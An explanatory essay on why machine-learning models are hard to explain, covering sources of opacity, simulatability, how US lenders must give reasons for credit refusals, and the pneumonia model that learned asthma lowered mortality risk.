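# Why machine-learning models are hard to explain: the sources of opacity and their effect on accountability

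## What makes a model opaque

Machine learning derives a decision rule from records of past cases, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. Banks use such rules to predict who will default on a loan, hospitals to predict which patients are in danger, and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. The rule is called a model, and the facts it uses about a case, such as income or age, are its features. Many models are hard to explain, both for the people they score and for the people who run them.

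A model is opaque when people cannot tell how or why it reaches its outputs. Opacity has different causes. A company may refuse to show its model to anyone, or a model may be published in full and still be too hard for anyone to understand. A court order to disclose the model would solve only the first problem.

### How a model learns from examples

Take a bank with files on 50,000 old loans. Each file holds the borrower's features and the outcome, repaid or not. The bank's analysts choose a general form for the model, with adjustable numbers in it, and a training program searches for the numbers that make the model's outputs fit the old outcomes best. In symbols, it looks for the settings θ that make

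(1/N) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

as small as it can. Here N is the number of loans, x_i stands for the features of loan i, y_i for what happened to that loan, f_θ(x_i) for the model's guess and L for the penalty on a wrong guess. Afterwards the analysts try the model on loans that the program never saw, because a model can fit its old examples very well just by memorising their accidents.

An underwriter who refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 43 per cent of their income has some reason for choosing that number, perhaps a bad one, and colleagues can ask for it. A model that learned the same rule would use 43 because it lowered the average penalty on old loans. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that machine learning is both powerful and difficult because training can pick up relationships that people overlook or cannot recognise, and the resulting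 model can be too complex for a person to parse. They grant that people wrote unreadable rules long before computers, but learned rules can be much less readable.

### Secrecy, expertise and two other obstacles

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three kinds of opacity. First, companies and states deliberately keep some models secret. Second, most people cannot read code, so they may not understand a model even when it is disclosed. Third, some models work at a scale and in a mathematical style that do not match human reasoning, so even a trained reader with full access cannot follow them.

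Selbst and Barocas extended the list to four, mainly to separate two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. The first source on their list is secrecy, which may cover a model's existence or only its workings. Firms have motives for secrecy, some of them respectable, since a model can be a trade secret and applicants who know the rules can game them. The second is the need for specialised knowledge. Neither has much to do with machine learning in particular, since a loan officer can also withhold reasons and a tax code also takes an expert to understand.

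They argue that inscrutability and nonintuitiveness set learned models apart. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so many and so entangled that a person cannot follow them, even with everything disclosed. It is nonintuitive when a person can read the rule but cannot say why it should hold. Their example of nonintuitiveness comes from hiring. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A model could use that fact through a single weight that is easy to read, but the weight may reflect some trait that nobody measured, or it may reflect a coincidence.

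A usable description of a model's rules can address inscrutability, but addressing nonintuitiveness requires explaining why the rules are what they are. Some critics would address nonintuitiveness by allowing only causes into a model, rather than mere correlations. Selbst and Barocas doubt that this would help, because the real causes of what people do (mood, sleep, food, deliberate choice) can be as tangled and surprising as a correlation in a database.

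### Four properties, one loan applicant

Inscrutability sounds like a matter of degree and taste, but Selbst and Barocas tie it to four mathematical properties: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality. An invented lender is enough to show them all. Let x be an applicant's debt ratio, the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments, and let f(x) be the risk of default that the lender's model puts out. Here are three models the lender might end up with:

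- a straight line, f(x) = 0.02 + 0.20x
- a U-shape, f(x) = 0.04 + 2(x − 0.30)²
- a jump, which follows the straight line up to a ratio of 0.43 and adds 0.10 to it above that point

| Debt ratio | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| U-shape | 12% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| Jump at 0.43 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 22% |

A model is linear if each unit of change in a feature changes the output by the same amount, whatever the values of the other features. With n features it has the form f = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ. For example, in a linear model that predicts risk from debt ratio alone, ten more points of debt ratio might always add two points of risk. Anyone who knows the predicted risk for two different debt ratios can calculate it for any other.

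Monotonicity is a weaker condition than linearity. Raising the feature may change the output by different amounts, but only ever in one direction. Either f(x) ≤ f(x′) for every pair with x < x′, or f(x) ≥ f(x′) for every such pair. A risk that doubled with every 0.20 increase in debt ratio would be monotonic but not linear. People are bad at guessing how large such a curve gets, but they can still tell which way it moves and use one known output to bound others. If the model rates an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.30 as safe enough, it will also pass an otherwise identical applicant with a ratio of 0.25.

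When the relationship between debt ratio and risk is U-shaped, telling applicants that their ratio counted against them doesn't tell them whether to raise or lower it. A lender's data might well produce this shape if people with hardly any debt also had hardly any record of repaying the bank. The bank could refuse an applicant with a ratio of 0.10 and truthfully say, "your debt ratio counted against you". If the applicant then paid off half the debt, the risk predicted by the U-shaped model would rise from 12 to 16.5 per cent.

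A model is continuous if a small enough change in a feature produces only a small change in the output. Formally, for any tolerance ε > 0, there is some distance δ > 0 such that moving x by less than δ moves f(x) by less than ε. The jump model fails this test at 0.43, where the risk is 10.6 per cent, because just above that ratio the risk is 20.6 per cent. It is still monotonic, so a model can be monotonic without being continuous. Its first four entries in the table match the straight line exactly, and someone could study a thousand applicants with ratios up to 0.43 without finding any sign of the jump.

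A curve that climbs from 10.6 to 20.6 per cent between 0.430 and 0.431 meets the textbook definition of continuity, but it is no more use to an applicant than a true jump. Jumps are a problem when nobody knows where they are. One known jump is rather easy to explain ("stay under 43 per cent"), and any lender that turns a score into a yes or a no creates one at the cut-off.

Dimensionality is the number of features a model uses. A person can draw a model with one feature as a curve on paper, and a model with two as a surface, but no single picture can show the whole of a model with more. Suppose the lender uses 30 features, all yes/no questions. They form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, and there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations of answers. Reading out the model's output for each combination, at one per second, would take about 34 years.

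Yet a linear model with 30 features consists of only 31 numbers. Change the answer to question 7 and the output moves by b₇, no matter what the other 29 answers are. The billion cases become a real obstacle only through interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Let z be 1 for a self-employed applicant and 0 for a salaried one, and let the model be

f(x, z) = 0.02 + 0.10x + 0.20xz.

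Ten more points of debt ratio now add one point of risk for salaried people and three for the self-employed, so a complete description of debt ratio's effect must also mention employment. With 30 features, any of the 435 pairs or 4,060 triples may interact in this way, and people can keep only a handful of variables in mind at once.

### Running the model in one's head

As a model loses each of these properties, people become less able to predict its output for new cases from the cases they know. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave this ability its usual name, simulatability, which means that a person can work out in their head what the model will output for a given case. Selbst and Barocas allow for a partial form, in which a person understands how only a few of the features affect the output. They call simulation "a remarkably flat and functional definition of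 understanding" because it leaves out why the model behaves as it does, but they treat it as the minimum that any richer understanding requires. They consider a model inscrutable once people cannot simulate it.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that even simple rules, if there are very many of them, produce a calculation that nobody can do in their head. A clear procedure can have the same problem. Nearest neighbours, an old method, finds the past case most like the new one and copies its answer. The instruction is easy to follow, but nobody could carry it out mentally over 50,000 loan files. Lipton therefore distinguishes simulatability, which is whether a person can work through the whole model, from two looser kinds of transparency: whether each part of the model makes sense, and whether the training method is open to view.

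Researchers have no agreed way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes one earlier attempt, which recorded how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's true output. The paper itself uses the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's notion ten years on and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, but the choice of limit remains a judgement call.

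### What people expect a rule to look like

Psychologists have more direct evidence about which rules people can hold in mind. In a function-learning experiment, a person sees one magnitude, such as the length of a bar, predicts a second magnitude from it, and then sees the right answer. After many rounds, the experimenter shows new values and stops giving answers.

Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues reviewed several decades of such work in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, and their order of difficulty closely follows the mathematical properties. People learn rising straight lines fastest, then other rising curves, then falling ones, then curves that change direction, and finally curves that go up and down repeatedly. They also learn a continuous relation faster than a jagged pairing of the same values. Parts of the ranking are less certain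 than others, because the last place is based on a single experiment, and whether people learn straight lines faster than other rising curves depends on the scale used to measure the stimuli.

People also start out expecting a straight line. When experimenters teach a curve under a neutral cover story, learners' first guesses match a straight line best. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer proposed in 1974 that learners test hypotheses in a fixed order, first a line, then a curve with one bend, then one with two. Busemeyer and colleagues complain that Brehmer never explained how a learner gives up a hypothesis. Some evidence, including preliminary results from Roderick Seow at Carnegie Mellon University, supports the idea that people switch rules suddenly rather than gradually.

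DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, gave the clearest picture of how people judge cases outside the range they learned from. They told 108 students that they would learn how much arousal a given dose of an unknown substance causes. Each student had 200 rounds with feedback, on doses between 30 and 70 on a scale that ran to 100. The true rule was a straight line for a third of the students, a rising curve that flattened out for another third, and an upside-down U for the rest. Early on, the straight-line group did best and the U group worst. By the end, the three groups performed similarly, with an average error of 2.4 on a response scale of 250.

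So people can learn a rule that changes direction, given enough practice. For doses outside the trained range, the students' guesses kept the general shape of each rule, but the errors grew, and seven of the 36 students in the U group failed to continue the curve on one or both sides. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, similarly reports that people who had learned a rule very well still fell back on their earlier expectations when they had to extrapolate.

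A few older studies come closer to the lender's case. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarises a 1973 dissertation by Paul Muchinsky in which people predicted a loan applicant's credit score from monthly debt and number of creditors. They did better when having more creditors went with a higher score, even though people would normally expect a lower one. In another 1973 experiment, by Timothy Earle, people could learn a rising straight-line relationship from the task alone, but they could use falling lines and U-shapes only after someone else described them.

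In one of these experiments, Warren Thorngate had people predict the answers of four types of person (married or single, male or female), and they learned a pure interaction about as fast as a simple effect. He attributed this to their learning the four types one by one, which is feasible with four types but not with a billion.

These experiments were all done in laboratories, mostly with students and mostly on one feature at a time, so they probably overestimate how well real applicants would work out a model's behavior. A student in DeLosh's experiment got 200 corrections on a single feature, while someone turned down by a bank gets one letter about dozens of features. Selbst and Barocas predict that if the bank offers a web page with sliders for changing the features, the applicant will focus on a few and treat their effect as "linear, monotonic, and independent". They cite no experiment,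 but the function-learning results suggest the same thing. An applicant who makes this assumption will predict the model well if its features do have such effects, but will otherwise be confident and wrong.

### Does the number of features drive the rest?

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) puts the four properties in a causal order. Learned models weigh relations among a great many variables, with billions of such relations in some models and trillions in the largest. Lazar argues that, partly because of this high dimensionality, the models are often nonlinear, non-monotonic and discontinuous, and that as a result they often pick out correlations nobody expected.

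Neither of these two steps is automatic. Arithmetic supports the first, since a flexible training method has many more places to put an interaction when it can try 435 pairs of features than when it can try three. But analysts can choose to hold a model with 3,000 features to a linear form, and the U-shape and the jump above both involved the same single feature. Having more features seems to create room for irregular rules, and the choice of form then determines whether the model uses that room.

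The second step looks weaker. A rule that predicts a long stay in a job from a person's browser uses a single yes/no feature with a single weight, and the correlation is baffling even though the rule is as regular as possible. Strange correlations can evidently come from the data as well as from the shape of the model. Lazar qualifies the claim with "in part" and "often", so one counterexample does not refute it. The claim would be stronger if a model's surprising correlations disappeared when its makers removed features or straightened its curves, and weaker if such correlations turned up in small, smooth models. Credit scorecards, a pneumonia model and a Dutch welfare model with 315 features could all provide evidence.

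### What an explanation is for

How much a missing property matters depends on what the explanation is for. Lazar gives the example of explaining a Lego castle to someone who wants to build one too, where a good explanation lets them build it. Selbst and Barocas find several purposes in the debate over models. Some writers hold that people deserve reasons as a matter of dignity, whatever they do with them, while the other purposes are more practical.

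- An applicant may want to act on the decision and get a different answer next time. For this it is enough to know how the model behaves near the applicant's own case, and whether the rule is a good one does not come into it.
- An applicant may want to contest the decision. A wrong income on file is easy to contest once the bank reveals which income it used. To attack the inference that the bank drew from correct facts, the applicant will probably need the logic of the model as well.
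- A regulator, a court or the public may want to judge whether the basis of the decisions is sound. Here even a model that everyone can simulate may fall short, because its rules can be plain to see while the reasons for them remain unknown.

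## Credit scorecards and the reasons US lenders must give

A credit scorecard is a table of points. The lender assigns points for the applicant's payment record, credit use, length of credit history and other factors, then compares the total with a cut-off. Anyone who has the card and the applicant's file can do the sum on paper, so a scorecard is about as easy to simulate as any model in wide use. US law has also required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Scorecards are therefore a good test of whether a simple model is enough to settle why an applicant failed.

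### How a scorecard assigns points

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe the usual construction. Analysts sort each feature into categories, such as bands of credit use (the share of their credit limits that borrowers have drawn). For each category they then compute a weight of evidence, which compares how common the category was among past defaulters with how common it was among everyone else:

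WoE = log(share of defaulters in the category / share of non-defaulters in the category)

Suppose 30 per cent of defaulters had drawn more than 80 per cent of their limits, against 10 per cent of other borrowers. The weight for that band is log 3, or about 1.10. A regression then finds one multiplier β for each feature, and the model predicts

log-odds of default = a + β₁WoE₁ + … + βₙWoEₙ

where the odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Lenders usually rescale each term into a whole number of points, with more points for lower risk.

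The model is linear in these weights but not in the raw facts. Someone whose credit use rises from 79 to 81 per cent may lose a dozen points at once, and a middle band may well score best. Neither makes the model much harder to simulate, because the card lists every band and its points. The card is easy to use because it has no interactions between variables. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, credit use of 85 per cent gets the same weight in a fifteen-year-old file with no missed payments as in a two-year-old file with recent arrears.

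That simplicity can make a scorecard miss how one factor changes the effect of another. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files in which a short history raised the risk for people who used little credit and lowered it for people who used a lot. Where the length of a file carried real information about an applicant, a scorecard-style weight pointed in the right direction only 28 per cent of the time. Because they built the reversal into the data, the figure shows what a scorecard can miss but is little evidence of how often real ones miss it.

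### The duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and in 1976 it gave applicants the right to know why they were refused credit. Under *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* in the U.S. Code, a lender must tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses them, it must either give the specific reasons in the refusal letter or tell them that they have 60 days to ask for those reasons.

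Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones (CFPB, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). A lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or failed its internal standards.

Congress wanted the reasons to educate applicants and deter discrimination. A passage of legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* illustrates the educational aim with applicants who learn that they have moved or changed jobs too recently, or have already borrowed too much. As for deterrence, the theory was that lenders who have to explain themselves will discriminate less. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that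 this works only if the stated reasons match the real ones, since otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of race and give a harmless reason instead.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender relied on a credit report. *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports* in the U.S. Code requires the lender to notify the applicant and disclose any credit score it used. The lender must also list up to four "key factors" that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors don't count as reasons for the refusal, so a lender that uses a purchased credit score in its own model may have to give the applicant two lists, one for the score and one for the decision.

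*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the CFPB's official comments on Regulation B, limits what lenders must explain. The reasons they give must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and they may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. They may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. They must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

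The law requires lenders' reasons to be accurate but openly allows them to be unintuitive. The sample credit-scoring letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists four reasons, including "Type of occupation". An applicant who gets that letter learns that their job lowered their score, but not which jobs score better or why.

### One scorecard, three lists

A hypothetical scorecard with a cut-off of 90 points gives up to 60 points for past delinquency (fewer missed payments earn more points), up to 50 for credit use and up to 40 for length of credit history. An applicant scores 20, 35 and 10, a total of 65, so the lender refuses the loan.

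A lender can find the reasons by seeing where the applicant lost the most points, but it must first choose a starting point for measuring those losses, and there are several options.

| Compared with | Past delinquency | Credit use | Length of history | Reasons, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum (60, 50, 40) | 40 short | 15 short | 30 short | delinquency, history, use |
| The average applicant (30, 30, 35) | 10 short | 5 above | 25 short | history, delinquency |
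| The average applicant who just passed (45, 25, 22) | 25 short | 10 above | 12 short | delinquency, history |

Every row has the same model, applicant and decision, but the reasons change with the baseline. When the applicant's points are compared with the maximum, delinquency is the main reason and credit use comes last. Comparing them with the average applicant's points instead makes history the main reason and removes credit use from the list, because the applicant's 35 points for credit use are better than average.

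The official comments describe the last two comparisons, with all applicants and with those at or slightly above the passing score, and accept any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either. In this example, the two approved methods give different first reasons. The comments don't mention comparison with the maximum. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021), which evaluates a neural network sold by the credit bureau Equifax, calls this method "points below maximum". *Did You Know*, a page by the credit-score company VantageScore, tells consumers that any score short of perfect comes with negative reasons, even an 825, which is 25 points below the top. That makes sense if the comparison is with the maximum, but somebody with 825 might have no shortfall to report against an average.

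In symbols, let pⱼ(xⱼ) be the points that applicant x gets for feature j, and let b be the benchmark. The gap between them is

score(b) − score(x) = Σ [pⱼ(bⱼ) − pⱼ(xⱼ)]

Each term in the scorecard involves only one feature, so once the lender has chosen a benchmark b, there is exactly one way to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the benchmark score among the features. The scorecard itself does not determine b. The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines key factors as the reasons that lowered the score, in order of their effect on it. This definition assumes that each score has a single such order, but even in a linear model the order depends on the choice of benchmark.

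If a card has a dozen features, the letter will leave most of them out, so the choice of benchmark determines which ones the applicant hears about. The choice matters even with three features, when the letter has room for all of them, because it determines which comes first. An applicant who reads "length of history" first can do little except wait, while one who reads "past delinquency" first has reason to check the credit report for a payment wrongly recorded as missed. Full marks on delinquency would raise this applicant's score to 105 points, enough to get the loan.

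### When features no longer have their own points

Many lenders have replaced scorecards, often with boosted trees. This kind of model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. One tree might count credit use only for applicants whose oldest account is under four years old. A given level of credit use is then no longer worth the same number of points for every applicant.

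Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. Compared with an approved profile, an applicant has a short credit history, high credit use, a past delinquency and several recent inquiries. The delinquency raises the log-odds of default by 3 and the inquiries raise them by 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Short history and high credit use raise them by 4, but only when they occur together. The applicant's log-odds are therefore 9.5 higher than the approved profile's, and the lender has to decide how to divide the 4 between short history and high credit use.

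A lender can start from the applicant's profile and correct one factor, in which case correcting either history or credit use removes the whole 4. It can also start from the approved profile and worsen one factor, in which case neither history nor credit use has any effect on its own. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022), a proposal from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, uses the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could switch from the approved profile to the applicant's. Whichever of the two interacting factors switches second gets the 4, so each gets 2 on average.

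| Method | Short history | High credit use | Delinquency | Inquiries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one factor in the applicant's file | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Spoil one factor in the approved profile | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Average over all orders | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

For a scorecard, all three rows would be identical. Here only the last row adds up to the real gap, which is the main attraction of its method. But a letter giving two reasons based on that row would list delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either history or credit use would help the applicant more. Shanklin and colleagues observe that if the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's credit use, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

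Listing the factors whose correction would help the applicant most doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies when *either* factor is bad, and the applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that lenders need to justify how they divide joint effects, but offer no rule of their own. Their example is invented, with numbers that put both interacting factors just below the cutoff, so it doesn't show how often real letters go wrong in this way.

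Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of benchmark changes the answer. They trained boosted trees on simulated credit files, set the cut-off to refuse the riskiest 20 per cent, and looked at 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 who had only just passed, and used Shapley values to divide the gap among six groups of features. In one version they drew the 50 at random, and in the other they picked those whom the trees treated most like the refused applicant.

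The switch changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants. When Sudjianto and Burakov instead kept the same 50 people for comparison and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, the leading reason changed for only about 7 per cent. The lender's choice of comparison group therefore mattered much more than the model's errors. Both groups were people who had just passed, so a lender could probably defend either under the CFPB's comments.

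One simulated applicant, whom they chose because the change was unusually large, had an account at least 90 days overdue and had drawn 53 per cent of a $30,809 credit limit. The random comparison group had also drawn 53 per cent on average, but only about half of them had any delinquency. Compared with this group, delinquency contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76, which other features partly offset, and credit use contributed slightly less than zero. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency, but they had drawn only 27 per cent on average. Compared with that group, credit use became the leading reason at 1.14 and delinquency fell to 0.61.

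An accurate reason could still mislead the same applicant. In the comparison with the random group, the age of the credit file made the second largest contribution, although the oldest account was more than 24 years old. This was due to the reversal that Sudjianto and Burakov had built in, which made heavy users of credit look safer with a young file. A lender could follow the rules by writing only "length of credit history", and the applicant would almost certainly conclude that 24 years was too short.

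The lender also has to decide how to group the features. Credit use is the balance divided by the credit limit, so Sudjianto and Burakov treat the three as one group. Their result doesn't show whether a high balance or a low limit was responsible. Adding up separate values for each feature wouldn't help, because in general the sum differs from the value for the group. Every lender with a scorecard also groups features, but the points for a group on a scorecard are the sum of the points for its members.

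### What a short list assumes and leaves out

Even if every lender used the same benchmark and the same division, some of the trouble with these letters would remain. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) examine explanations that name a few features and withhold the rest. These include the reasons in US refusal letters and counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change to a case that would have altered the decision ("had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved the loan").

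Principal reasons are the features that counted most heavily against the applicant, including any the applicant can't change. A counterfactual describes the smallest change that would have led to approval, and may not mention the feature that counted most. Barocas and colleagues worry that a list of easy changes could hide a decision based mainly on something like race, and persuade applicants that they could have controlled the outcome. A list of principal reasons is better suited to exposing such a decision, though it may be useless as advice.

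They identify four assumptions behind the belief that such lists help people.

- **A feature corresponds to something a person can do.** Nobody can simply raise the number in the income box. An applicant might change jobs, which raises income but resets length of employment to zero, and a model that uses both may refuse again. If the letter mentioned only income, the applicant had no warning.
- **The lender can compare features on one scale by looking at its data.** One lender's records might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might make it $10,000. Neither figure reflects what the change would cost the applicant in money, time or effort.
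- **The features matter only for this decision.** Staying in a job to lengthen one's employment record is bad advice for somebody who needs the health insurance that a new job would bring.
- **The model is stable, monotonic and limited to yes or no.** Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year following the advice may meet a different one. Loans also come with interest rates, and the way to qualify for an expensive loan may differ from the way to qualify for a cheap one.

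The second objection applies less to a scorecard than to other models. Points already put every feature on a common scale, its effect on the score, so the lender doesn't need to convert years into dollars. But points don't measure the effort needed to earn them. Thirty missing points for length of credit history may take ten years to earn, while fifteen for credit use might take one repayment.

Monotonicity matters because the CFPB lets lenders name a feature without saying whether the applicant's value was too high or too low. If a model scores people with two to four years in their job above people with five or more, a letter that names only "length of employment" is as unhelpful as one that names only a debt ratio whose effect is U-shaped. Lenders can prevent this by forcing a model to be monotonic in a given feature during training, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone would allow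 a real credit model to reward lower income. Lenders could also state the direction. In a model with interactions, that statement would hold only for that applicant, but it would at least tell the person with the 24-year-old file that the file's age had counted against them.

Their larger complaint is that lenders have power over applicants, because the lender picks which features to reveal and the applicant can't tell what it left out. When a lender explains how to qualify for a loan, it can describe the changes that would lead to the interest rate that earns it the most. To give advice that suits each person, it would have to know about their health, family and plans, which few people want to share with a bank. Letting applicants test many possible changes would avoid that, but with enough results somebody could reconstruct the model, so companies that want to keep it secret will resist.

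Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders should, at a minimum, disclose the method they use to generate reasons. This would take little effort. In the scorecard example, applicants would need only a short phrase, such as "compared with applicants who just passed", to know which of the three lists they are reading. Barocas and colleagues also suggest a legal duty to choose explanations in the applicant's interest, and research into what people do after a refusal. They found it unclear whether lenders use the two methods in the official comments.

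### Is complexity an excuse?

In June 2022, the CFPB addressed boosted trees and similar models. It concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A second circular, in 2023, covered lenders that use data from outside the usual credit file. According to a copy posted by Compliance Alliance, the CFPB wrote that overly broad or vague reasons do not comply.

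The technical evidence supports the CFPB on complexity. Sudjianto and Burakov computed exact Shapley values for their boosted trees, which took 64 runs of the model per comparison applicant with six groups of features. With 30 separate factors it would take more than a billion runs, but a lender can group the factors or approximate the values. A lender can therefore give reasons that are accurate, in the sense that the numbers follow from the model, even if nobody can simulate the model. But it cannot claim that the model determined the choice of benchmark and method.

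The accuracy of the reasons depends on consulting the model itself. Some lenders might prefer to fit a simpler model to the complex one's outputs and take the reasons from that. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* found that the simpler model gave illogical explanations that would mislead consumers.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars had interpreted an existing duty, and the statute, Regulation B and the official comments still require specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed an explicit statement that complexity is no defence, but did not replace it with any text that allows the defence. Under Appendix C, lenders still cannot just tick the nearest box on a standard form. A lender that looks only at bank references, for example, must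 write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a rule in effect since 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group, whatever the lender intended. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) describes the statistical analyses that the agency will no longer use to apply the test. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on intentional discrimination. But a letter giving reasons to one applicant is a poor substitute for those statistics, because it can show that the lender counted the applicant's occupation against them but not that occupation excluded one group far more often than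 another.

In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for the decision.

The AI law Colorado passed in 2024 covered important decisions about jobs, housing and insurance as well as loans. As first passed, it required a company that used AI in an unfavourable decision to disclose the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed, and the type and source of the data it used. People could also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators have since amended the law, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 text took the idea of "principal reasons" from credit law but did not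 specify how to find them, so a company could have given the same applicant any of the three lists.

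## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia must decide whether to admit the patient or send them home with antibiotics. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to use old hospital records to learn which patients could safely go home. One of their models contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers had all the data and had built every model themselves, so none of what followed was due to secrecy.

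### Eight methods and one strange rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals with pneumonia. About 11 per cent of them died. Clinical experts chose 46 features, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

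The researchers used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those had died. When the selected group made up about 30 per cent of patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of the group had died, whichever model was used. When it made up between 10 and 60 per cent, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

The models differed much more in size. The smallest used nine features and ten numbers, few enough for a doctor to work through on paper. The neural network, which passes the features through layers of weighted sums, used every feature and about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues noted that it was hard to see what such a network had learned or to add medical knowledge to it.

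Another method produced if-then rules. One rule in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in their blood is above 47.5. A single rule like this is easy to read, but the rule sets in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules, so nobody could have worked through a whole set in their head.

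Neither paper mentions the rule that asthma lowered risk. That account comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project. The rule reflected a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

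The records could therefore answer one question, but the doctor was asking another:

- what the models estimated: P(death | features, the care such patients usually get)
- what the doctor needed: P(death | features, sent home)

Cooper and colleagues knew that their data covered only people in hospital, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying there would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that sent patients home at random would have made this assumption unnecessary, but it would have been unethical. The assumption fails badly for asthma patients, because their low risk was partly a result of being in hospital.

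### Why the researchers rejected the neural network

The project planned a clinical trial, and its most accurate models were neural networks. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers judged the neural networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of death.

The researchers could have dealt with asthma in the network by dropping the feature, for example, or by retraining without asthma patients. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home.

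The logistic regression had also learned to rate asthma patients as low risk, but the researchers could find the one weight responsible and change it from negative to positive, or to zero. As with the web-browser rule in hiring, a single weight encoded a strange correlation, which is more evidence against Lazar's view that such correlations often come from irregular models. The network's complexity made such patterns harder to find and fix, but it did not cause this one.

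The evidence about the network itself is indirect. Caruana and colleagues write that it had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern, because the rule-based model had, but they report no check. They could have run the network twice for each test patient, once with asthma and once without, and compared the outputs. That would have taken about 4,000 pairs of runs per yes/no feature. This check could still have missed a harmful pattern that appears only in some combination of features, so the researchers had reason to be cautious, but the network could be at least partly inspected.

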